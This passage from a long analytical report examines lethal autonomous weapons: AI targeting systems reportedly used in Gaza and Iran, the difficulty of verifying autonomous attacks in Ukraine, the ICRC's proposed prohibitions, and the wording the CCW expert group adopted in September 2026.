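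One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found roughly one in ten to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone listed.

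The Israeli army rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to make sure an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the officers spoke anonymously and the army has not opened its records. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they dispute how much thought went into the approval.

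If the officer's description is accurate, Lavender is in one way closer to the red line than the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because it picked out individual people and the drone was looking for tanks. The appeal's phrase "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" could cover it, since an officer who checks only whether a target is male has not really chosen him. But a pilot then dropped an ordinary bomb, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, however little the officers thought before they approved a name. Stop Killer Robots also distinguishes autonomous weapons from "military AI more broadly", which it says reports have linked to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran.

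The pace was also high in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure does not show how long anyone thought about each target, because many officers worked at the same time and may have prepared some strikes long before. Mako says that under current American practice AI may help to find, identify or rank targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack.

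One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. AI's role in the strike is still disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

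Outdated intelligence can cause deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed old maps. Software could make such a mistake more likely if it showed a busy officer an old entry as a new proposal. To know whether this happened in Minab, an investigator would need to see what the officers saw on their screens. Even if, at worst, they approved the school as a target without looking, that would be a failure of human approval, not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

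### Why proof is hard

The table sets the cases against the different things that "crossed" could mean.

| Case | Kills without an operator's choice | Software chooses among objects | Software chooses among people | Verified death from an autonomous attack | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | No software | No software | Yes | Yes |
| Ships' defensive guns | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
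| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Drones that finish an attack after the link fails | No, except by mistake | No, except by mistake | No, except by mistake | No | Yes |
| Test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | One developer says so | Unknown | One developer's account suggests it | No | No |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Probably | Probably, within a station that people chose | No | Three deaths; autonomy not independently verified | Repeated tests |
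| Armed sentries | Makers say no | No | Able to detect people; makers say operators decide | No | Yes, with operators |
| Lavender and Maven | No, people approve | Proposes them | Lavender reportedly proposed them | No | Yes |

No case clearly shows software choosing among people, so Gisel was right that there is no confirmed evidence. But such evidence would be very hard to get. The same drone may have a pilot on one flight and fly itself on the next, and the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly switched modes mid-flight. A soldier under attack or a bystander filming it cannot tell whether a pilot is flying the drone.

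The wreckage seldom helps, because a drone that works properly blows itself up. If one fails to explode, a missing antenna can rule out control by radio, and the code can show what the software was able to recognise. Investigators would need a recording from the drone itself to learn what it selected as a target. Mako notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to verify and "easier to deny". The Ukrainian investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had left it unencrypted, and the Russians can easily encrypt it in future.

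The people who know what happened have reasons to mislead others. STM wanted to avoid a scandal, and Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote. Ukraine's government gains sympathy when it exposes Russian autonomous drones and loses some when a Ukrainian developer boasts about his own.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. If drones had picked out and killed a few dozen soldiers on their own in the past two years, the public record might look much as it does now. Both armies in Ukraine have tested the technology, the computers are cheap, and each side has a strong reason to do without drone pilots, who are prime targets. These facts and Kokhanovskyy's account make it more likely than not that a machine has already chosen a person to kill somewhere in Ukraine. "Dangerously close" fairly describes what has been confirmed, but it probably understates what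 has happened.

Governments might act before anyone proves whether the line has been crossed. Mako points out that even disputed or misunderstood reports can change what armies buy and how they plan to fight. A general who believes the enemy has drones in "Terminator mode" will want some too, even if the enemy has only tested them once.

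## The prohibitions and restrictions the ICRC wants, and whether existing law is enough

Guterres and Spoljaric called for "clear prohibitions" in August 2026 but did not name any. Three days later, the ICRC published its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which supplies some of the missing detail. The paper proposes additions to the draft then before the Group rather than a complete treaty. The rest of the ICRC's proposals are in its legal paper on autonomous weapons and in the draft clauses of its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which it sent to Guterres in March 2024.

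The ICRC had wanted international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but until May 2021 it left open whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. In a position paper that month, it asked for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and limits on all the others (ICRC, 2021). It has since changed some of the details but kept this outline.

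| | 2021 position paper | Legal paper (2025) and working paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | A separate ban | Working paper: keep the draft's ban on using them |
| Weapons aimed at people | Ban if "designed or used to apply force against persons" | Ban if people trigger the weapon or its target profile represents people |
| Kinds of target | Limits, "such as" to objects that are military by nature | Only objects that are military by nature |
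| Duration, area and scale | Limits, without figures | Legal paper: limits, still without figures |
| Places with civilians | Limits, "such as" keeping to places without civilians | Legal paper: only places without civilians |
| Supervision | People can supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off | Legal paper: the same where feasible; otherwise the weapon must destroy or disable itself |

### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

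Under the draft clauses of 2024, the ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that fails either of two tests. Users must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will work, especially what will make it fire. They must also be able to predict its effects and limit them as the law requires.

An officer may understand that a munition attacks any large, hot vehicle but be unable to predict its effects because he or she doesn't know how many tractors are in the valley. Another munition might have hit only howitzers in a thousand trials, but if its engineers cannot explain why, nobody knows what would make it go wrong.

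"Explain" is the hardest word in the clause to satisfy. Engineers can measure how often a trained image recogniser is right, but they often cannot say why it took one particular shape for a howitzer. Almost every weapon with such software fails if an explanation has to include that reason, but most pass if it is enough to say that the shape closely matched the target profile. An expert who spoke to Defense One (2021) about the ICRC's then-new position expected this kind of argument, predicting that if governments took up the proposals, they would start to debate what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

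The ICRC has not settled whether the ban should cover all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning or only those that learn during use. In a statement after one of the Group's sessions, it said the ban would cover weapons that learn targets during use, "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". Its legal paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, but its detailed argument is mostly about software that changes after an attack has begun. The broader ban would cover many of the drones that armies are now developing, while the narrower one would cover very few.

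In its August working paper, the ICRC accepted two paragraphs already in the draft instead of proposing a new one on unpredictable weapons. One prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and the other required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The 2024 clause would also have stopped governments from producing, stockpiling or transferring unpredictable weapons. If a treaty bans only their use, a government can stockpile them and decide in a crisis that they are predictable enough to use.

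### Weapons that target people

The ICRC asked the Group to add a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its proposed paragraph covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that comes from the 1997 landmine treaty. It also covers weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. The ban would presumably apply to a munition that homes in on the signal of a particular phone, because the phone represents its owner, even though the munition never senses a human body.

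The ban applies to weapons that are either designed or used in this way. Otherwise a manufacturer could sell a drone for hunting vehicles and leave the customer to load it with pictures of soldiers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the same point in November 2026. He called for a ban on weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", as Edwards (2026) puts it in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Türk also wants to ban weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

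The working paper would prohibit governments from developing and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The 2024 version also prohibited buying, stockpiling and transferring them, as it did for unpredictable weapons. The ICRC did not explain why it shortened the list of prohibited acts. A shorter paragraph was probably easier to add to a nearly finished draft, but it would allow a country to buy such weapons abroad and store them.

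The ICRC's main legal reason is that a target profile cannot track who has surrendered or been wounded. The ICRC also makes an argument about scale. The laws of war forbid an army to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, even if everyone it attacks is a soldier. If an officer sends 200 drones over a trench and none can recognise a wounded man, some will dive at soldiers whom earlier drones have already put out of action. The ICRC thinks such an attack could break the rule, depending on the circumstances, even though nobody ordered the killing of the wounded.

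### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

The ICRC would let armies use the remaining autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Existing law also allows attacks on civilian objects that temporarily have a military role. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. An army could still bomb the hotel under the ICRC's proposal, but a person would have to choose it as the target. The chair's draft included this limit in December 2025 but no longer did by August, so the ICRC asked the Group to restore it.

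The limit on places with civilians is potentially much stricter, and the ICRC has worded it in different ways. The 2024 clauses tell users to avoid "concentrations of civilians". In the legal paper, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Because a barn is a civilian object, the officer looking for howitzers in a valley of farms could not launch the munition under this stricter wording, even at night with every farmer gone. The 2024 wording would probably allow the launch. The August paper does not propose new language on this point.

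The ICRC also wants to limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, but it gives no numbers. Some weapons treaties do set numerical limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain munitions from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. The 1996 rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. One time limit could hardly suit both the open ocean and the edge of a town, but without any figure an officer has to guess how long a weapon may search.

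Finally, people must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, but only "to the maximum extent feasible". When this isn't feasible, for example because the enemy has jammed the radio link, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup such as a battery that runs out. The ICRC added this requirement after 2021. It makes the scheme more realistic, because armies want autonomy largely to cope with jamming, but it also means the ICRC would accept some weapons that nobody can call back.

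### Four weapons under the ICRC's scheme

**A ship's missile defence** would remain legal. It fires at incoming missiles, which are always military and have nobody inside. It covers a small area around the ship, and the crew can turn it off. The main difficulty is the limit on using it where civilians are present. The ICRC gives the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, as an example of a suitable place. But a destroyer in the Strait of Hormuz is surrounded by tankers, and its captain would not turn off the gun to protect them while a missile approached. Governments with navies would insist on the milder wording or an exception for self-defence.

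**A loitering munition that seeks radars** would also be legal, under tighter conditions. A military radar is a lawful target by nature, and its emissions make it unusually easy to identify. But the munition may search a large area for hours, and a radar can stand on the roof of an apartment block. The officer would have to limit where and how long the munition searches, keep it away from civilians, and be able to call it off or rely on it to destroy itself. Some munitions on the market could meet these conditions over a desert but not over a city.

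The ICRC makes one allowance for such attacks. If an army launches several munitions to destroy an air-defence network, it may weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike against that strike's contribution to the whole operation. It may not do this for a munition that roams around looking for unrelated radars.

Under the ICRC's proposed rules, a drone that selects and attacks soldiers autonomously would be illegal everywhere, even if it were more accurate than a sniper or the nearest civilian were 50 kilometres away. The same drone would be legal if a pilot picked each soldier, because the ICRC suggested in 2024 that the limits need not apply when people use such a weapon non-autonomously.

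**A weapon that keeps learning in the field** would probably fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, even if it was initially set to attack only tanks. If it adjusts its target profile after each strike, it may learn within days that tanks usually stand next to fuel trucks and start attacking the trucks. It would then no longer be using the profile the officer approved. The ban would not apply if the weapon learned only to fly better in the wind, because what it attacks would not change. Engineers could also collect its recordings, retrain the software at a base and test it before the next launch. That would require a new legal review but would not make the weapon illegal in itself.

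### Vehicles with people in them

The 2021 position paper was unclear about crewed vehicles. The ICRC wrote that its ethical concerns were most acute when weapons target people directly, rather than unmanned objects such as missiles. A crewed tank fits neither category, though a footnote acknowledged that attacks on crewed vehicles could raise similar concerns. The proposed ban on weapons that "apply force against persons" could also have covered a munition that kills a tank's crew.

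The new wording avoids this problem by making the ban depend on what triggers the weapon. A tank triggers an anti-tank munition, so the ban does not apply, whatever happens to the crew. The ICRC lists both tanks and armoured personnel carriers as objects that are military by nature. A carrier may have ten infantrymen inside, and an officer may attack it mainly to kill them. Under the ICRC's scheme, an autonomous weapon could not be used to target those men while they walked along a road, but could in effect be used to target them once they were in the carrier. The rule of proportionality would not protect them either, because it covers only harm to civilians.

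Many soldiers travel in less obviously military vehicles. The proposed rules would bar autonomous weapons from attacking a bus that carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, though a person could order an attack on it in the morning. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is harder to classify, because only the gun is military by nature. If the software recognises the truck by the armed men standing in it, the target profile arguably represents people, and the ban on targeting people would apply.

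Motorcycles make the distinction even harder to draw. Russian troops have used them in assaults in Ukraine, and a rider and motorcycle appear as a single object on a heat sensor. A target profile for motorcycles would in practice be a profile for people riding them. The ICRC's scheme should exclude such a profile anyway, because motorcycles are not military by nature.

Governments have argued for years about whether an anti-vehicle mine counts as an anti-personnel mine if its fuse is so sensitive that a person walking past can set it off. Some classify the mine by the designer's purpose alone, while others consider what it does. The same dispute could arise over a munition that searches for warm engines but attacks people around a campfire. A treaty should say whether such a munition is an anti-personnel weapon or a badly adjusted anti-vehicle one.

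### What existing law already forbids

The United States and Russia object that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In comments for Guterres's 2024 report, the United States wrote that this law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". Russia's delegate took the same position in September 2026.

They are right about much of it. The law prohibits any weapon that an army cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects it cannot limit. It also prohibits careless use of a weapon that would be lawful elsewhere. An officer who sends out a munition to destroy troop carriers, knowing that civilian trucks in the area could trigger it, is launching an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC agrees, and says that the most unpredictable weapons are already illegal, so its ban on them would mostly clarify existing law. Human Rights Watch complained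 in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the first five paragraphs of prohibitions in an earlier draft largely repeated existing law.

The ban on targeting people would add a good deal more to existing law. Soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are out of action, and no rule requires a human to pick each one. The ICRC does not dispute this, but it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. That risk does not make every such attack unlawful. A drone attack on an isolated trench full of healthy, fighting soldiers could well be lawful today.

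The strongest legal argument against new bans starts from the fact that the law of war judges an attack by whom it harms and whether the attacker took proper care, whether the weapon is a spear or a drone. Suppose an officer can attack a trench near a farmhouse with either an autonomous drone or 200 artillery shells. The duty to take precautions might require the drone, because it is less likely to kill the farmer. An absolute ban would leave the officer with the shells, or with a piloted drone if the enemy was not jamming the link.

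The ICRC replied to a version of this argument in 2021. It said the comparison should be between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use weapons against targets they choose, not between machines and humans. An officer who has not chosen the target knows less about it, so the ICRC thinks autonomy makes attacks less precise. That is true of many attacks but not necessarily of all, since a gunner who fires at a map square may know even less about the target than an officer who sends an autonomous drone there.

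The United States also wanted governments to clarify existing law before any treaty negotiations, using a proposal it had made with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations between governments with such different understandings were "likely to fail". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and senior officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

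### Legal reviews of new weapons

Governments that think existing law is enough often point to legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. They must do this while developing or buying the weapon, before most of the law of war applies.

A good legal review could stop some dangerous weapons. Suppose a lawyer reviewing the howitzer munition asks what else fits the target profile, and further tests show that it attacks harvesters. The lawyer can then reject the weapon, demand better software or approve it only for places without farms. The reviewer has to understand how the weapon works to do this, so a thorough review would already rule out many unpredictable weapons. The ICRC says rigorous reviews should lead armies to adopt many of the limits it wants.

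The United States (2020), which has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, told the Group that it is good practice for armies to consult lawyers regularly during development and to review a weapon again when they modify it. Frequent software updates make this harder. A drone manufacturer at war might release one every week. Most updates fix minor faults, but one that changes which shapes count as a tank in effect creates a new weapon. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Governments have not agreed on this. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate said the Group had run out of time to settle when and how to review modified weapons. France listed the same gap.

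Weapons reviews also depend on trust, because the army that wants the weapon usually reviews it and the protocol does not require it to publish the results. Few governments are known to carry out reviews systematically. The reviewing lawyer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use. If the manufacturer tested it only on familiar ground, the lawyer may never learn how much worse it performs elsewhere, which was the problem with Shaya's vehicle recognition software.

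Even a perfect weapons review could not replace the proposed ban on targeting people, because reviewers apply existing law. If that law allows a machine to target soldiers in an isolated trench, reviewers have to approve a weapon that does so reliably.

### How much human control the law requires

Almost every government says that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but the treaties do not specify how much. The ICRC concludes from the existing rules that, to direct an attack and limit its effects, people must control the weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself at every moment.

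Two armies could accept this and still behave very differently. One might send a munition over two square kilometres for ten minutes, while the other sends the same munition over a whole district for six hours and says its commander studied the map carefully. Both can claim that a human exercised judgement. A court could decide that the second commander had no reasonable basis for predicting the result, but probably only years later, if the case reached court at all.

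In March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or something close to it, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Russia's delegate also called human control important but wanted each state to decide on its form and methods. This would let an army set its own standard and certify that it had met it. Austria's delegate warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which Russia's position would produce.

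The ICRC's proposals would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. The limit on kinds of target is fairly clear, because officers usually know whether they are attacking a tank or a hotel. Without specific figures, however, the proposed limits on time and area are barely more precise than existing law.

### Who answers for an unforeseen attack

Suppose the munition kills a farmer in a harvester. The officer followed the instructions and a lawyer had approved the weapon, but nobody had tested it on harvesters.

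The officer has probably not committed a war crime. The International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined, normally requires intent and knowledge. The officer meant to hit a howitzer, and the engineers did not intend to kill a farmer either. Prosecutors could try to hold a more senior commander responsible, but the usual rule concerns crimes by subordinates, and a munition cannot commit one.

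The officer's government is easier to hold responsible, because a state answers for everything its armed forces do. It owes compensation if the attack broke the law. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, the attack may have been lawful despite the mistake, and the farmer's family has no claim under the laws of war. If someone should have thought of harvesters, the family has a claim in theory, but would need records that the army controls to prove it.

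The difficulty of holding people criminally responsible for mistaken attacks predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Humans chose the target, and the crew mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban were using. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and it did not consider the attack a war crime because it was unintentional.

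Autonomous weapons could make such outcomes more common, because more people would die in attacks that nobody specifically intended, and opaque software could hide what someone ought to have foreseen. The ICRC warned in 2021 that users of an unpredictable weapon could not explain a strike on a particular person well enough for a court to hold anyone to account. But it left the subject out of its later legal paper, and governments remain divided. Robert in den Bosch, the Group's chair, told Reuters in March 2026 that some governments wanted new rules to close gaps in accountability, according to ThePrint.

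A treaty could make prosecution easier without changing the rules on intent. In 2024 the ICRC proposed requiring states to impose criminal penalties for prohibited activities. A prosecutor would then need to prove that an officer knowingly launched a banned weapon, which is much easier than proving the officer meant to kill a farmer. Specific limits on time and area could also make prosecution easier. But if the officer kept to all of them and the munition hit the harvester anyway, the farmer's death would still be an accident under the treaty.

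### Why governments sometimes write rules that overlap

The best case for new rules on autonomous weapons is that officers who have to make a quick decision, and engineers who have to design a weapon years earlier, need something more specific than a duty to take care. Most countries have speed limits for a similar reason, even though they also forbid dangerous driving. A driver who races past a school is already breaking the general rule, but drivers know from the speed limit what they may not do, and the police don't have to argue at length about whether the driving was dangerous.

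Landmines are the closest precedent. In 1907 governments agreed on rules for naval contact mines, including a requirement that some become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996 by requiring fences, monitoring and limited lifetimes. The general ban on indiscriminate attacks also applied to landmines during much of this period, but armies kept laying them where civilians walked. In 1997 many governments stopped trying to manage the risk and banned anti-personnel mines. Deaths and injuries from mines then fell greatly, although the United States and Russia never joined the ban.

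An opponent could answer that governments had decades of evidence about mines but have no confirmed case of an autonomous drone picking out a person. The ICRC thinks the lack of cases is a reason to act now, because bans have worked best when they came before armies depended on a weapon. It cites blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets, which governments renounced in 1868. Neither was as useful to an army as a drone that can keep fighting after losing contact with its operator, so these successes are weak evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work.

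The objection that existing law is enough is fairly convincing for unpredictable weapons. A treaty would help by defining them and making the ban easier to enforce, but an army that obeyed current law would already avoid most of them. The objection fails for anyone who wants to stop machines from targeting people at all, because current law sometimes allows it. Governments that oppose a ban also have strategic objections and doubt that anyone could verify compliance, but on the law, they can argue that machines should be allowed to attack soldiers whom a human could lawfully attack. The ICRC disagrees, and clarifying the present rules will not settle that disagreement.

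## The text governments agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, ten days after the appeal, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains the set of elements that states had told the Group in 2023 to formulate. Most of them restate humanitarian law or give armies practical advice. The elements include no ban on weapons that target people or on weapons with unpredictable effects, although the chair's draft still had a ban on the second group in July.

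The elements are not legally binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the Group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They first describe the weapons, then cover the applicable law, prohibitions, human control, measures over a weapon's life, and accountability.

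### From the December draft to the last night

In den Bosch had been revising his rolling text since 2024. According to the heading of the version dated 18 December 2025, the Group's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group (GGE on LAWS in UN documents) had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but no part was final until the whole text was. Delegations met again in March. In den Bosch issued a new version on 5 June and made it the core of his draft final report in July. He held three informal consultations in August, the last on the day of the appeal.

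When the final session opened on 31 August, In den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On Thursday 3 September he circulated a revised draft and explained what he had removed. The main deletion was a paragraph saying that states shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully. Some governments had rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. He thought "should" would be worse, since it might weaken duties that states already have, so he deleted the paragraph.

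The United Nations transcript of the debate shows that Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this, but that most delegates who spoke that day thought they had nearly finished. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland and Brazil warned against cutting anything more of substance, and Belgium's delegate said "the only way to build from here is up".

The draft nevertheless got shorter again. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, and the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows no formal session on Friday morning. On Friday afternoon he suspended the formal meeting until half past seven and proposed to "stop the clock", a fiction that lets diplomats finish late without officially missing their deadline. The report the Group adopted on Friday night left out the safeguards on reliability that Armenia's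 delegate had welcomed in the draft on Thursday.

Austria's delegate complained the next week that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The delegate did not name them, and informal meetings leave no transcript, so it is hard to match each cut to a government. Russia and the United States are obvious candidates, because both think existing law is sufficient. In Thursday's debate, Russia wanted more fine-tuning, and the American delegate said the main work left was to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything else. That aim would explain several of the cuts. The same day, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms in the draft that humanitarian law does not use.

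### Paragraph 25: which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes and criticises this wording. The Group calls the paragraph a "characterization" rather than a definition, and states remain free to revise it.

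Before the Group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch put on record his understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, the test is what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

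A test based on purpose would have been easy to get around. A manufacturer could sell a drone as a piloted weapon with an autonomous mode for emergencies, and an army could use that mode every day. The drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly switched to "Terminator mode" in mid-flight. Under a test based on capability, such a drone is an autonomous weapon as soon as it can find and attack targets on its own, even if a pilot flies it on 99 missions out of 100. A navy also cannot exempt its automatic guns on the grounds that they are defensive.

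The disadvantage is that a weapon's capabilities can be hard to determine. DoDAAM's sentry gun could fire automatically until customers asked for safeguards and the company added a lock. If a locked function counts as a capability, the paragraph covers a great many weapons that armies now consider remote-controlled. If it does not, the paragraph would not cover such a weapon until an army unlocked the function, which could happen during a war. In den Bosch's statement does not settle whether a locked function counts.

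His reading does settle whether the paragraph covers weapons that weren't built to kill people. The December draft mentioned loss of life only in a sub-paragraph, which made clear that a weapon still counted if an army used it only to destroy objects. The final version mentions loss of life in its main sentence, so a government might have concluded that a munition built to destroy radars falls outside the paragraph. But in den Bosch said that "is capable of" also covers the manner of engagement, so the munition counts because it can kill the radar's crew.

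#### The "specific group of targets"

Under the same paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people only set its potential targets or describe their characteristics. The paragraph makes an exception for a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.

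If an officer has a photograph of six howitzers beside a barn and sends six munitions to destroy them, the exception applies because the howitzers are a specific group. If the officer instead sends the munitions to look for howitzers anywhere in the valley, the exception does not apply, because "howitzers" is only a category and the munitions' software determines which objects belong to it.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives a good legal reason for the distinction. An operator who preselects the target can finish verifying it before launching the weapon, but if the machine selects the target, part of the verification has to wait until after the launch.

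The exception is less convincing when the group moves. An officer might identify a column of 14 armoured vehicles and launch munitions that arrive 20 minutes later. By then the column may have entered a town and mixed with buses. The officer chose the group, but the software must identify which vehicles still belong to it, and can make much the same mistakes as if it were searching for any armoured vehicle. The paragraph would be safer if it required the group to stay identifiable until the attack.

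In den Bosch's explanation also does not limit the exception to objects. If an officer watches a platoon walk into a wood and sends drones after those soldiers, the soldiers also seem to be a specific group of targets. The drones might then fall outside the description even though they were searching for people with nobody at the controls. It is unclear how this fits with the emphasis on capability, since the same drones could hunt for any soldier. In den Bosch said only that the two sentences "are to be read together and consistently".

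Nobody in the room contested his statement. Ireland and Colombia later treated it as part of what the Group had achieved, and Colombia wanted future work to build on it. But it is a chair's explanation and not part of the paragraph, so a government that comes to dislike it can say that it agreed only to the text.

#### Sari's objection

Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This excluded a military weather station, for example, because a missile battery may use its data but can fire without them. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing and avoids a term they understood in different ways. Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, another may confirm what it is and a third machine may attack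 it. These roles can change from one minute to the next, so nobody could say in advance which combination of machines is the autonomous weapon.

Sari adds that, read literally, the paragraph could cover individual sensors merely because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. This reading is a little strained, because the paragraph attributes the capability to the whole combination, and a sensor such as a weather station cannot attack on its own. The point about changing networks is harder to answer, because an army that reviews a drone and a radar separately may never review what they do together.

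### The law and the prohibitions

The adopted text affirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The December draft stated that this law applies "regardless of the technology used", but In den Bosch dropped the reference to technology in September because some rules concern only particular weapons. That correction is sensible, since the protocol on blinding lasers, for example, does not apply to other weapons.

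The changes to the prohibitions are more serious. The December draft prohibited attacks on civilians with any autonomous weapon, and the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit. According to the ICRC's delegate at the preparatory meeting, this last prohibition had broad support throughout the Group's work, but it is not in the final text.

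Delegates described the remaining text differently. France spoke of "clear prohibitions", while Brazil regretted that clear language on prohibitions had been diluted. Spain was pleased that the text combined prohibitions with regulations. Cuba had wanted the same combination but did not think the text reflected it.

The law has not changed, and armies still may not launch attacks whose effects they cannot limit. The word "anticipated" was useful because much depends on how well an officer can predict what an autonomous weapon will attack. A government might also one day cite the deletion as evidence that states never accepted such a rule. Panama's delegate tried to prevent this by stating that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

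### Control and human judgement

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September this became "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the initial wording but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

The reversed word order matters because "human" no longer clearly modifies "control". A delegate who wanted to leave room for automatic safeguards might prefer it. But if the text also makes clear that the control belongs to humans, as Greece understood, the practical difference is small.

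The loss of "context-appropriate" probably matters more, though it is hard to say whom it helps. The phrase suggested that an officer needs closer control over a town than over the open sea, but it also let each army decide what a context required. Without it, the text still requires control but is even less clear about how much. Italy's delegate described the human element as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". An officer who approves a target profile and draws a box on a map could claim indirect control over everything the weapon then does.

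The December text required human control to ensure compliance with international law, and with humanitarian law in particular. The September text refers instead to "international law applicable in armed conflict". This wording suits a convention about war, but it does little to address the ICRC's concern that police forces might one day use weapons designed to target people.

#### The limit to military objects

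The December draft also listed ways to put human control into practice. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should be able to switch the weapons off or make sure the weapons disable themselves. They should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

This last measure came closest in the draft to a ban on targeting people. A soldier is not an object, so an army that followed the measure literally could have sent an autonomous drone after a tank but not after an infantryman. It was still far from a ban because it used "should", covered how armies use weapons but not what they build, and gave the protection of civilians as its purpose. A government could have argued that attacking soldiers in a trench with no civilians nearby fell outside that purpose.

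The restriction had been dropped before the hectic last week. It was missing from the July draft, as the ICRC complained in August, and that draft was substantively the same as the 5 June version. In den Bosch therefore removed it in the months after he issued the December draft, and the Group did not restore it in September.

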